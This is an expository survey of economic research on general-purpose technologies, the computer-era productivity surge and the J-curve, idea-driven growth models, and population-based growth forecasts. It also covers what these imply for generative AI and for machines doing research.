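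Electricity and information technology differ in ways that neither model specified in advance. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread more broadly through the economy, while information technology seemed more revolutionary and its price fell sharply. Productivity growth slowed more in the era of information technology, so a forecaster who had used electrification to predict the early effects of computers would have expected too mild a slowdown.

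The lags before the main gains vary just as much. Crafts counts about 80 years for steam, starting from Watt's engine, and about 40 for electricity, starting from the first commercial power stations. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates are debatable. Counting from the engines that miners used before Watt would make the lag for steam decades longer.

David and Wright are cautious about the analogy between dynamos and computers. They think electrification shows that a few decades without visible gains don't prove that a technology has failed, but not that a surge must eventually come or that computers will spread along the same path.

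There is also no agreed way to tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of 16 past examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet, that includes the three-masted sailing ship and lean production. David and Wright criticized such lists in 1999 and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

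Hall and Trajtenberg, in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, looked for a more objective way to identify general-purpose technologies. They examined three million US patents from 1967 to 1999 and ranked them by measures such as the number of later patents that cited them and the variety of fields those citations came from. Most of the top twenty concerned information and communications technology, including software for internet transactions. The result is reasonable, but the method relies on years of later citations, so it identifies a general-purpose technology only after other inventors have started building on it.

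### Generative AI as a dynamo or a microscope

Generative AI gives economists a chance to apply the theory before they know the outcome, though some deny that AI is a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) argues that economists have been too quick to call it one, and suggests treating it as a large technical system instead.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) defend calling generative AI a general-purpose technology and also consider the label "invention in the method of invention". In the longer 2025 version, Baily and colleagues distinguish three types of invention, using the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope as examples. The light bulb's direct contribution was a single level effect. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, prompted a series of further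 inventions, each with its own level effect, which together kept growth higher for longer. The microscope was an invention in the method of invention because it made research itself more productive. This idea goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925, and Griliches described hybrid corn in almost the same words.

The distinction matters for long-run forecasts because a better research tool can affect every later invention. Baily and colleagues expect such tools to raise productivity growth for a sustained period. Whether the increase is permanent depends on the idea production function. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a single improvement in research methods makes productivity much higher, perhaps over decades, but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

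Baily and colleagues judge whether generative AI is a general-purpose technology by examining how widely it has been adopted, whether it leads to further inventions and whether the technology itself is improving. The evidence on adoption is mixed. The Census Bureau found that roughly a fifth of US firms use AI, while a McKinsey survey that mostly reached large corporations put the share at 88 percent in November 2025. In a Gallup poll from late 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily.

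The other two conditions have stronger support. Developers have built chatbots, programming assistants and robot controllers on the underlying models, and have turned some models into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The price of a given amount of computing also fell by about 98 percent between 2007, when a $349 graphics chip could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and 2024, when a $299 chip could perform 15.1 trillion.

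Baily and colleagues support the claim that generative AI is an invention in the method of invention by describing how researchers can use it to observe, analyse, organise and communicate. It can restore missing parts of telescope images, extract patterns from large bodies of text, and simulate a drug trial or an industrial process before anyone runs it. Researchers can also use it to draft grant applications and literature reviews, although checking the drafts may offset part of the gain.

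Their statistical evidence is less direct:

- The annual number of AI-related patents in the United States began rising in 2018 and has stayed about 50 percent higher since 2019. These patents show more research on AI, which need not mean that AI has made research more productive. Most of the increase also came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.
- Scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than of employment. This is good evidence of use, but it does not measure how much more they discover.
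- From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. Companies have an obvious incentive to mention AI when investors are enthusiastic about it.

A more direct test would compare the cost of reaching a given research result with and without the technology, across many fields.

IMF (2025) describes AI as probably both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the first industrial revolution was a new method of invention, not rapid short-run productivity growth. On that reading, generative AI could transform research and still have little effect on output for some time.

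Baily and colleagues expect a "noteworthy increase" in labour productivity, but their forecast is hard to prove wrong because they give no figure or date and think a wide range of outcomes is plausible. They also caution that many firms will have to reorganise before they benefit, and that companies may be building more data centres than they will need. They add that recent productivity growth, the baseline for any forecast, already includes gains from older digital technologies, such as earlier forms of machine learning, and that those gains may be fading. Generative AI would then have to replace them just to keep productivity growing at its recent pace.

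## Computers and the missing productivity growth

Economists mostly studied the effects of steam and electricity in retrospect, but they forecast the effects of computers while firms were still adopting them. Their forecasts were too low in the mid-1990s and too high ten years later.

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US companies were spending billions of dollars on computers, yet labour productivity (output per hour of work) had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year since 1973, roughly half its earlier pace. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

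### Why computers contributed so little before 1995

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) argued that there was no paradox, because computers were still too small a part of the economy to contribute much to growth. They estimated computers' contribution to output growth by multiplying computers' share of income by the growth rate of the computer stock, as Crafts later did for steam engines.

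Oliner and Sichel could not observe computers' share of business income directly, so they estimated it by assuming that a dollar of computers earns the same net return as a dollar of any other capital. That return was 12.3 percent a year between 1970 and 1992. Computers also lost 24.3 percent of their value each year, so a computer worth $1,000 had to bring in $366 a year to cover both. Still, computers earned only 0.6 percent of business income, because firms owned so few of them relative to buildings and other machinery.

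The stock of computers grew by 27.6 percent a year, and 0.6 percent of 27.6 is about 0.17. Oliner and Sichel averaged year-by-year figures and estimated that computers contributed 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth of 2.77 percent. Computers made up 2 percent of business capital in 1993, compared with about 18 percent for railways in 1890.

More generous assumptions did not change the estimate much. A study of 367 large firms had found that computers earned a return of 81 percent a year, more than twice the baseline's 36.6 percent. At the 81 percent return, computers contributed only 0.35 percentage points to growth in 1987–91. At the baseline return, including software and the staff who run computers raised the contribution to 0.40 points for 1987–93.

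In a comment published with the paper, the economist Jack Triplett accepted the arithmetic but doubted that it answered Solow. The method credits computers only with what they earn as capital. If they also help firms find better ways of working, that gain goes into TFP instead.

Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware, software and computer staff together contributed 0.39 percentage points to growth in 1993. For 2003, they projected a contribution of 0.27, 0.44 or 0.56 points, depending on how fast firms kept buying. A fourth scenario, "takeoff", followed Paul David's argument about the dynamo. Nearly half of American workers used a computer by 1993, about the level of adoption after which electric motors had brought their largest gains. If the net return on computers then rose from 13.4 percent to 49 percent, the contribution would reach 0.99 points. Oliner and Sichel doubted that a takeoff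 had begun, but they said that signs of one would include radically new uses spreading widely and much faster growth in the stock of computers.

### The surge

The stock did start growing much faster. Oliner and Sichel repeated the exercise in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) with data through 1999, and extended it to all information technology (IT), meaning hardware, software and communication equipment.

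| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Annual growth of the hardware stock | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Hardware's contribution to output growth (points a year) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of all IT capital (points a year) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Annual growth of labour productivity | 1.43% | 1.61% | 2.66% |

Hardware and software together added 0.93 percentage points a year to growth in 1996–99, almost exactly their contribution for 2003 in the takeoff scenario. The agreement is partly luck, because the scenario relied on computers' net return more than tripling, while the later estimate relies mainly on the stock growing twice as fast. The later figures also include more kinds of software, and including them would have raised the 1994 estimates too.

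US labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. More IT capital per hour of work accounts for 0.46 points of the rise, and faster technical progress in making computers and their chips accounts for another 0.26, about two thirds in total. Oliner and Sichel inferred the progress in chip-making from prices. If a chip maker's input costs are stable and it can keep cutting its prices and stay in business, it must be making more chips from the same inputs.

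By 1999, the internet had hardly affected productivity. On a high estimate, online sales came to $135 billion that year. If selling online saved 10 percent of the cost, the savings were about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the best-known sceptic. He attributed much of the acceleration to the business cycle, and argued in 1999 that improvements in computer manufacturing explained the rest. On that view, using computers had added nothing to the acceleration elsewhere in the economy. Revised national accounts weakened the claim. According to Oliner and Sichel, Gordon's method with the revised data gave an underlying acceleration of 0.5 percentage points, of which computer manufacturing explained only 0.3.

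Growth accounting allowed much larger disagreements. Two of Oliner and Sichel's colleagues at the Federal Reserve also estimated the contribution of computer hardware to growth. Karl Whelan's estimate was 0.82 percentage points a year for 1996–98, and Michael Kiley's was minus 0.27 for 1985–98. Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and that during an investment boom this disruption reduces output by more than the existing computers add.

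### Forecasts that the surge would last

The official statistics were slow to show the surge. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) recounts how the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of 1996 labour productivity growth from 0.8 percent in early 1997 to 1.9 percent a year later and 2.7 percent by 2007. Anyone extrapolating from the data available in January 1997 would therefore have projected a slump that had already ended.

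The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, forecast in that month that labour productivity would grow by 1.2 percent a year for ten years. In January 2001 it forecast 2.7 percent. Both forecasts were about half a percentage point above the average that the statistics then showed for the previous ten years, so the CBO was also close to extrapolating from past growth.

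Economists who modelled the technology explicitly reached similar answers. Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, derived a range of 2 to 2.75 percent from assumptions about semiconductors. The low figure applies if chip technology returns to its historical rate of progress and the IT industries stop growing as a share of the economy. The high figure applies if progress slows only halfway to that rate and the industries keep gaining share. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected 2.21 percent in 2002 and 2.6 percent in *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (2006).

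Labour productivity in US business grew by about 3.25 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and by just under 1.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2015.

| Forecast for the next ten years | Predicted growth per year | Approximate actual growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBO, January 1997 | 1.2% | 3.25% for eight years, then 1.5% |
| CBO, January 2001 | 2.7% | 3.25% for four years, then 1.5% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, August 2002 | 2.21% (range 1.33–2.92%) | 3.25% for two years, then 1.5% |
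| Oliner and Sichel, 2002 | 2–2.75% | 3.25% for two years, then 1.5% |
| CBO, January 2005 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, March 2006 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, February 2007 | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The forecasts cover slightly different parts of the private economy, but that can't explain errors this large. The forecasts from 2001 and 2002 were reasonable as ten-year averages, because the surge still had a few years to run. Those from 2005 to 2007 were too high by about a percentage point, even though the forecasters had a decade of good data on the surge. Jorgenson and colleagues' 2002 range included the pace that followed, while Oliner and Sichel had thought growth below 2 percent less likely. Oliner and Sichel's model could not have predicted when the surge would end, because it described only steady growth. They presented it as a way to generate a plausible range,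 not as a forecasting model.

In retrospect, the surge looks like a level effect. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year before 1995 and again after 2004. In the nine years between, it grew by 3.25 percent a year, which left output per hour about 17 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Computers explain only part of that increase.

Forecasters then lowered their expectations again. In 2001, the CBO had projected GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year. In a 2015 Cato Institute volume, Jorgenson and two other co-authors projected 1.75 percent a year for 2012–22.

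### The productivity J-curve

A company that buys new software usually also has to train its staff and reorganise their work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that these efforts distort measured TFP while a general-purpose technology is spreading. The statistics count the hours spent on training and reorganisation, but mostly leave out the intangible capital those hours produce, which will be useful for years.

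Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the way the firm works, so measured output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the new design lets them make 104 units, which puts measured productivity 4 percent above its starting level. True TFP never changes. In the first two years the firm also produced a redesign that measured output leaves out, and the extra 4 units are the return on it. Measured productivity follows a rough J shape over time, dipping and then rising above where it started.

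For the whole economy, the model gives the error in TFP growth as

understatement of TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here s is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and m is the total value of the assets that firms create for each dollar of measured investment. If m is 10, each dollar spent on software comes with $9 of unmeasured investment. Suppose s is 2 percent, investment grows by 8 percent a year and the stock grows by 5 percent. Official TFP growth is then too low by 9 × 0.02 × 3, or 0.54 percentage points. If investment growth later drops to 3 percent while the stock still grows by 5 percent, official TFP growth is too high by 0.36 percentage points. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep making unmeasured investments.

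Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated m from the stock market. If investors value a firm at more than the assets on its books, the difference may reflect intangible capital. Each dollar of research and development was associated with $2 to $3 of market value. They lacked the data for the same test on software and hardware, so they relied on an earlier estimate of about $12 of market value per dollar, with a standard error of $4, and mostly assumed m was 10.

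Software caused the most error in measured total factor productivity (TFP). Research and development caused almost none, because firms' spending on it has grown steadily for decades. In a revised version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that true TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

These amounts are large, but they do not explain the slowdown. The revised levels imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Official TFP growth had fallen by 1.23 points, from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–17. In the 2018 version, the correction made the slowdown larger, at 1.68 points, because it added more to growth during the surge than afterwards.

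The estimates also depend heavily on m. Share prices can be high because a firm has a monopoly or because investors are too enthusiastic, and neither is a sign of intangible capital. If m were 2 instead of 10, the correction would be a ninth as large.

### Rival explanations for the slowdown

Any explanation of the slowdown has to apply outside the United States too. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same research, Syverson (2022) counts slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

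Unmeasured output from digital products, many of which are free, seems unlikely to explain much of the missing productivity growth. Equitable Growth's *Why the mismeasurement explanation for the U.S. productivity slowdown misses the mark* describes a test by Syverson, who found that internet-related industries would have had to grow by 170 percent between 2004 and 2015, three times as fast as they did, for their unmeasured output to explain even a third of the shortfall. Statisticians also missed some output before 2004, so mismeasurement would have had to become much worse at about that time to explain the slowdown.

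Gordon argues more broadly that computers and the internet matter less than electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine did. If he is right, growth should rise in a single burst and then return to its old pace. His earlier claim that the boom explained much of the productivity surge has held up less well, because output per hour rose by 2 percent during 2001, far more than is usual in a recession, and productivity growth stayed high for another three years.

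Others think the delay is normal, as it was with electric motors, and that the best uses of computers are still to come. Under the J-curve explanation, by contrast, part of the gain has already happened but does not appear in the statistics.

The best way to distinguish these explanations would be to watch measured TFP once investment in software stops growing faster than the stock of software. The J-curve theory predicts that measured growth will then rise above true growth, especially in firms that invested heavily beforehand. If firms have merely been slow to find good uses for computers, measured growth may rise too, but true growth, which corrects for intangible capital, should rise with it. If Gordon is right, there should be no lasting rise. If the missing value is in free services, TFP may never capture it, but the amount of money people would accept to give up those services should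 be growing quickly.

Computer hardware offers a partial test of the J-curve, since investment in it has already slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this slowdown led official statistics to overstate TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016. Official statistics are expected to overstate growth in the later part of the J-curve, but official growth was still weak, so the payoff seems to have been small, at least for hardware.

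### What a forecaster can reuse for AI

In a separate essay on AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a technology and disappointment with the statistics can both be justified, because the statistics describe the past. In the 2018 paper they asked whether hidden investment in AI could explain why GDP was growing more slowly than before the 2008 financial crisis. That would have required $107 billion of unmeasured investment in 2017, or $2.70 to $4.10 for every dollar of recorded corporate spending on AI. They thought this was possible for 2017, but AI spending in earlier years had been much too small to explain the slower growth.

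Oliner and Sichel's arithmetic is the part of the computer record that is easiest to apply to AI. If AI equipment and software earned 3 percent of national income and the stock grew by 40 percent a year, the direct contribution to growth would be 1.2 percentage points a year. Growth of the stock is also a good early indicator. Oliner and Sichel identified it as one in 1994, and it then doubled as productivity accelerated. But the arithmetic leaves out whatever AI adds to TFP, so Triplett's objection is more serious for AI, which may do research, than it was for computers. Income shares could also change quickly if machines take over much of the work that people do now, and a forecast that holds those shares fixed would then be far too low.

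The timing is much less useful for predicting the effects of another technology. The surge in productivity growth from computers began when about half of workers used them, and it lasted nine years. The surge from electric motors began at a similar level of adoption, but two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and neither shows how long a surge from AI would last.

A prediction that AI will eventually raise productivity growth is hard to refute if it gives no date. Someone who believes it can treat weak growth as a sign of unmeasured investment and strong growth as the return on that investment.

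The J-curve formula can make such a claim testable because it ties the understatement of growth to investment that others can check. If measured AI investment is 1 percent of output, m is 5, and investment is growing 20 points faster than the stock, official TFP growth is 0.8 points too low. With the same investment figures, m would have to be 11 for AI to be hiding 2 points of growth. The understatement must end once investment grows no faster than the stock, so a forecast of AI investment can be used to predict when that will happen. If measured TFP growth has not picked up within a few years of that date, the hidden investment was probably worth less than it cost.

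## American research since 1950 and the theories of idea-driven growth

The economists who forecast the effects of computers had to assume how fast chips would improve. Endogenous growth models are meant to explain such progress by the amount of research people do. They are hard to reconcile with the American record since 1950, because the number of researchers has grown several times over and productivity growth has not risen. Economists have revised the models in two main ways, both of which can fit that record but lead to very different forecasts of growth once machines do research.

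### Why ideas differ from other goods

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) begins with a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Any number of people can use the same design for a hammer at once, but only one person at a time can use the hammer itself. Skills are rival, like hammers, because teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing.

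Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubles the engineering time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, its output of storage triples. Doubling every input, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output.

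If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales pay for the factory and the workers but leave nothing for the engineers who designed it. Romer concluded that inventors need some power to charge more than that cost. In his model, that power comes from permanent patents on new kinds of machine. Rivals can't make a patented machine, but they can study it and use what they learn to design something else. Inventors therefore help later inventors without being paid for it, and firms do too little research.

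In Romer's model, machines never become obsolete. In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who would share the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, published a model in which each innovation replaces the last. The firm with the best version of a product has a monopoly until someone finds a better one and takes the market. This happens more often when there are more researchers. If it happens every five years on average, and each new version is 10 percent more productive, productivity grows by about 2 percent a year.

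The prospect of displacement makes an innovation less valuable. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent profit of $10 million a year is worth $200 million. With a 20 percent chance each year of losing the market, it is worth only $40 million. Growth can continue despite this weaker incentive to innovate (VoxEU, 2025). Firms may also do too much research in this model, because an innovator ignores the losses of the firm it displaces.

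### The idea production function

Most models of this kind contain some version of one equation:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research input, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, for instance by giving inventors more to recombine, and negative if people find the easiest ideas first.

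Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Romer set both exponents to 1. The term in A then disappears, and the growth rate is δ × R. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, two million produce 4 percent. Growth therefore accelerates for as long as the research workforce keeps growing.

Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He set φ to 1 because this simplified the algebra and he saw no evidence that research opportunities were diminishing. If φ were lower, growth would slow as skilled people moved from research to manufacturing.

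### The test against American data

*Time Series Tests of Growth Models* (Jones 1995) tested the prediction that productivity growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s, so productivity growth of 2 percent a year at the start should have risen to about 10 percent by the end. Instead, US total factor productivity (TFP) growth showed no distinct trend. In Japan, the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while TFP growth fell.

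One objection is that ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit. Jones replied that combining the United States, Japan, France and Germany would not explain why growth had not risen with research, since research had grown strongly in all four. Some other force could have cancelled the effect of the extra researchers, but it would have had to grow exponentially too. US growth was also so steady that extending the 1880 to 1929 trend in income per person would have predicted income in 1987 to within about 5 percent.

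### Semi-endogenous growth

A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), keeps most of Romer's model but sets φ below 1. The stock of ideas is then in the denominator of the growth equation, so growth slows as ideas accumulate unless research input keeps rising.

Suppose research input grows at a rate n and ideas grow at a steady rate g. The numerator, R^λ, grows at λ × n, and the denominator, A^(1 − φ), grows at (1 − φ) × g. The growth rate of ideas can stay constant only if these two are equal, so

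g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and n = 1 percent, g is about 0.33 percent a year, and productivity takes about 208 years to double. With φ = 0.5 and the same growth in research, g is 2 percent a year, and productivity doubles in about 35 years.

In this model, research subsidies raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. If a country with φ = −2 doubles the share of its workers in research, growth rises for a time and then returns to 0.33 percent. Productivity ends up about 26 percent higher than it would have been, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. In the very long run, research input can grow only as fast as the population, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent.

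The formula therefore implies that much of America's past growth was temporary. The share of US workers in research and development rose from about 0.25 percent in 1950 to 0.75 percent in 1993. Jones (2002) attributed 80 percent of recent US growth to rising research intensity and schooling, and an earlier draft of the paper was titled *The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth*.

Such a slowdown would be gradual. If φ is −2 and research input has long grown by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by 1.33 percent a year. If growth in research input then falls to 1 percent, productivity growth is still 0.86 percent after twenty years and 0.61 percent after fifty.

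US productivity growth slowed after 2004, but this only weakly supports the forecast. The draft's title gives no date for the slowdown, and American research spending kept rising as a share of output, so the supposed cause had not yet occurred.

### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

National data do not show whether ideas have become harder to find or researchers have spread themselves over more products. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, therefore looked at individual products and industries as well as the whole economy. They divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of what the research improves, such as crop yield, divided by that number.

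The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The number has grown by about 35 percent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has therefore fallen by roughly 7 percent a year.

Research on better seed for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat expanded greatly while yields kept growing at much the same pace, so research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 by 2006. The figure had risen in the decade before 1985, however, so ideas can become easier to find for a while.

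For the US economy as a whole, research input rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while growth was somewhat slower at the end than at the start. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every fourteen or fifteen years. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar result.

Research productivity can fall rapidly even when φ is high. With λ = 1, 1 − φ equals the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth of what researchers are improving. For chips this is 7/35, or 0.2, so φ is 0.8. For the whole economy it is about 3, so φ is about −2, as in the example above. Chip research lost productivity faster than American research in general, but chips improved so much more that each doubling made the next only slightly harder. An estimate for one field is therefore a poor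 guide to another, including AI software.

The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. By that measure, going from one million transistors to two million counts as much as going from one billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many. Percentages are the right measure for explaining steady income growth, but a researcher who produces less percentage growth than a predecessor may be achieving as much or more by other measures.

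The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Some people blame red tape or a worse research culture, and some economists think firms now spend more effort on protecting profits. If these explanations account for much of the decline, φ is higher than estimated.

### Spreading research over more products

A second group of economists kept φ at 1 but assumed that a larger population develops more products. Young published the first of these *second-wave* endogenous growth models in *Growth without Scale Effects* in 1998. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has ten researchers. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, so each product still has ten and improves at the same rate as before.

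These models restore two features that Jones's repair removed. In them, a permanent rise in the share of workers who do research permanently raises growth, and productivity can keep growing without population growth. The second feature matters for any long-run forecast because populations may stop growing.

Jones (1998) shows in *Growth* that the repair works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, research per product increases and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, research per product falls, and long-run growth again depends on population growth. But a small departure from proportionality would be hard to notice. If the number of products were proportional to population to the power 0.9, a tenfold increase in population would raise research per product by only 26 percent.

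The evidence from chips seems to favour Jones, since 18 times as many researchers worked on the same product without speeding up its improvement. Defenders of the second-wave models reply that a product can run out of room for improvement while the economy does not, because entrepreneurs move on to new products. They also report that their theory predicted TFP growth better than the semi-endogenous one in years outside the data used for fitting, although it did not fit the earlier data much better. They already knew the growth figures for the years they predicted, so this was not a true forecast.

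Philip Trammell, who reviewed the growth models with Anton Korinek, recently pointed out a stranger implication. Suppose each of the 100 products improves by 2 percent a year. If the same 1,000 researchers worked on only ten of them, each of the ten would improve by 20 percent a year. Even if abandoning the other ninety halved the value of output, the faster growth would make up the loss in about four years. Concentrating research on still fewer products would speed growth further, without limit in most second-wave models. Any country, and perhaps any large firm, could have tried this already, so it is hard to believe it would work.

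Trammell considers two explanations. The first, from Young's model, is that extra researchers on the same product soon achieve very little, so concentrating them would not help. The second, which he finds much less plausible, is that the economy has been extraordinarily wasteful because each entrepreneur needs a separate product to earn a profit. His best guess is that most of the long decline in research productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find, as Jones assumes.

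### When machines do research

Population, researchers, products and the stock of ideas have all grown together, so it is hard to tell from the past which relationships would hold if one grew much faster than the rest. Machines that do research could make research input grow far faster than the population. On the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones names this as a longer-term force that could counter the slowdown, along with the talent the world has missed among women and in China and India.

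Suppose research input and the number of products have both grown by 4 percent a year, and productivity by 1.33 percent. A semi-endogenous model with φ = −2 fits this history exactly, and so does a second-wave model in which research per product has stayed constant (ignoring the direct benefit of having more products). Now suppose machines take over research, and research input grows by 30 percent a year. The table gives productivity growth in each model, with all rates compounding continuously.

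| Years after the change | Semi-endogenous, φ = −2 | Second-wave, products grow as fast as research | Second-wave, number of products stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.3% | 27% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 1.3% | over 500% |

The two second-wave columns differ only in what happens to the number of products. In the past, that number could have followed either the number of people or the number of researchers, and the record would look much the same. A forecaster now has to choose between these assumptions. Growth barely changes if each machine researcher works on something new, but it soon becomes impossibly fast if machines concentrate on existing products, unless returns diminish as sharply as Young assumed.

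The table also holds the growth of research input at 30 percent. If machines do all the work, including making more machines, better technology lets them multiply faster, and more machines improve technology faster. In the semi-endogenous model, output then reaches infinity at a definite date (a Type II explosion), even when φ is −2. Ideas still get harder to find, but research input grows quickly enough to compensate.

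Trammell's preferred version of the second-wave model gives a milder result. In its extreme form, no product can improve faster than some maximum rate, however many researchers work on it. This assumption is reasonable for physical processes, since no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Machines would still multiply at an increasing rate, but output would be finite at every date, making this a Type I explosion. If the maximum were 2 percent a year, the rate at which machines multiply would take about 35 years to double.

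Some of the difference should become visible before machines do all research. In a field where AI greatly increases research input, the semi-endogenous model predicts that existing products will improve faster, with diminishing gains as research increases further. If new products absorb the extra research, as in second-wave models, existing products should improve at about their old rate while the number of research projects rises. Evidence from one field would not show which model fits the whole economy, but it would be the first evidence from a period in which research input grew much faster than the number of people.

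## World output since prehistory and the forecasts drawn from it

US income has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but over thousands of years world growth has accelerated. The human population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 2.1 percent in 1968. A few researchers have extrapolated this acceleration to forecast when growth will next speed up, without using any information about the technology that would cause it.

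### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two old ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology increases the population without making people richer. The second is that every person has the same chance of inventing something. Since ideas are nonrival, technology improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people.

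With a fixed amount of land, output in the model is A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. Income per person is then A / p^(1 − α). If income stays at subsistence, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is 2/3. Technology itself grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Together these give

growth rate of population = c × p, with c = g / (1 − α)

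In exponential growth the rate stays constant, but in this model it doubles whenever population doubles. Population, p, increases by c × p² a year, so 1/p falls by a constant amount, c, every year. It therefore reaches zero at a definite date, when p becomes infinite.

Suppose c is 0.5 percent per billion people and the population starts at 1 billion. Then 1/p = 1 − 0.005t, where t is time in years. Population reaches 2 billion after 100 years, 4 billion after 150, 8 billion after 175 and infinity after 200. The actual population passed 1 billion around 1820, 2 billion around 1930 and 4 billion in the mid-1970s, so it stayed close to this path for about 150 years. On this path, it would have reached 8 billion by 1995, but it was only 5.3 billion in 1990.

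In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to the population record and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate has fallen by about half since its peak in 1968.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer fitted the equation to 37 estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1980. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The results were similar when he used only the data after 200 BC, and when he used three other sets of estimates. If technology improved at a rate unrelated to population, there should be no relationship between population and its growth rate.

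A single world history can't show whether population caused the acceleration, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another when the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, and rising seas covered the land bridges between them. In his model, regions with more land start with more people and should advance faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. A random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

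Kremer also calculated population densities for 1500, choosing c to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km² | People per km² in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
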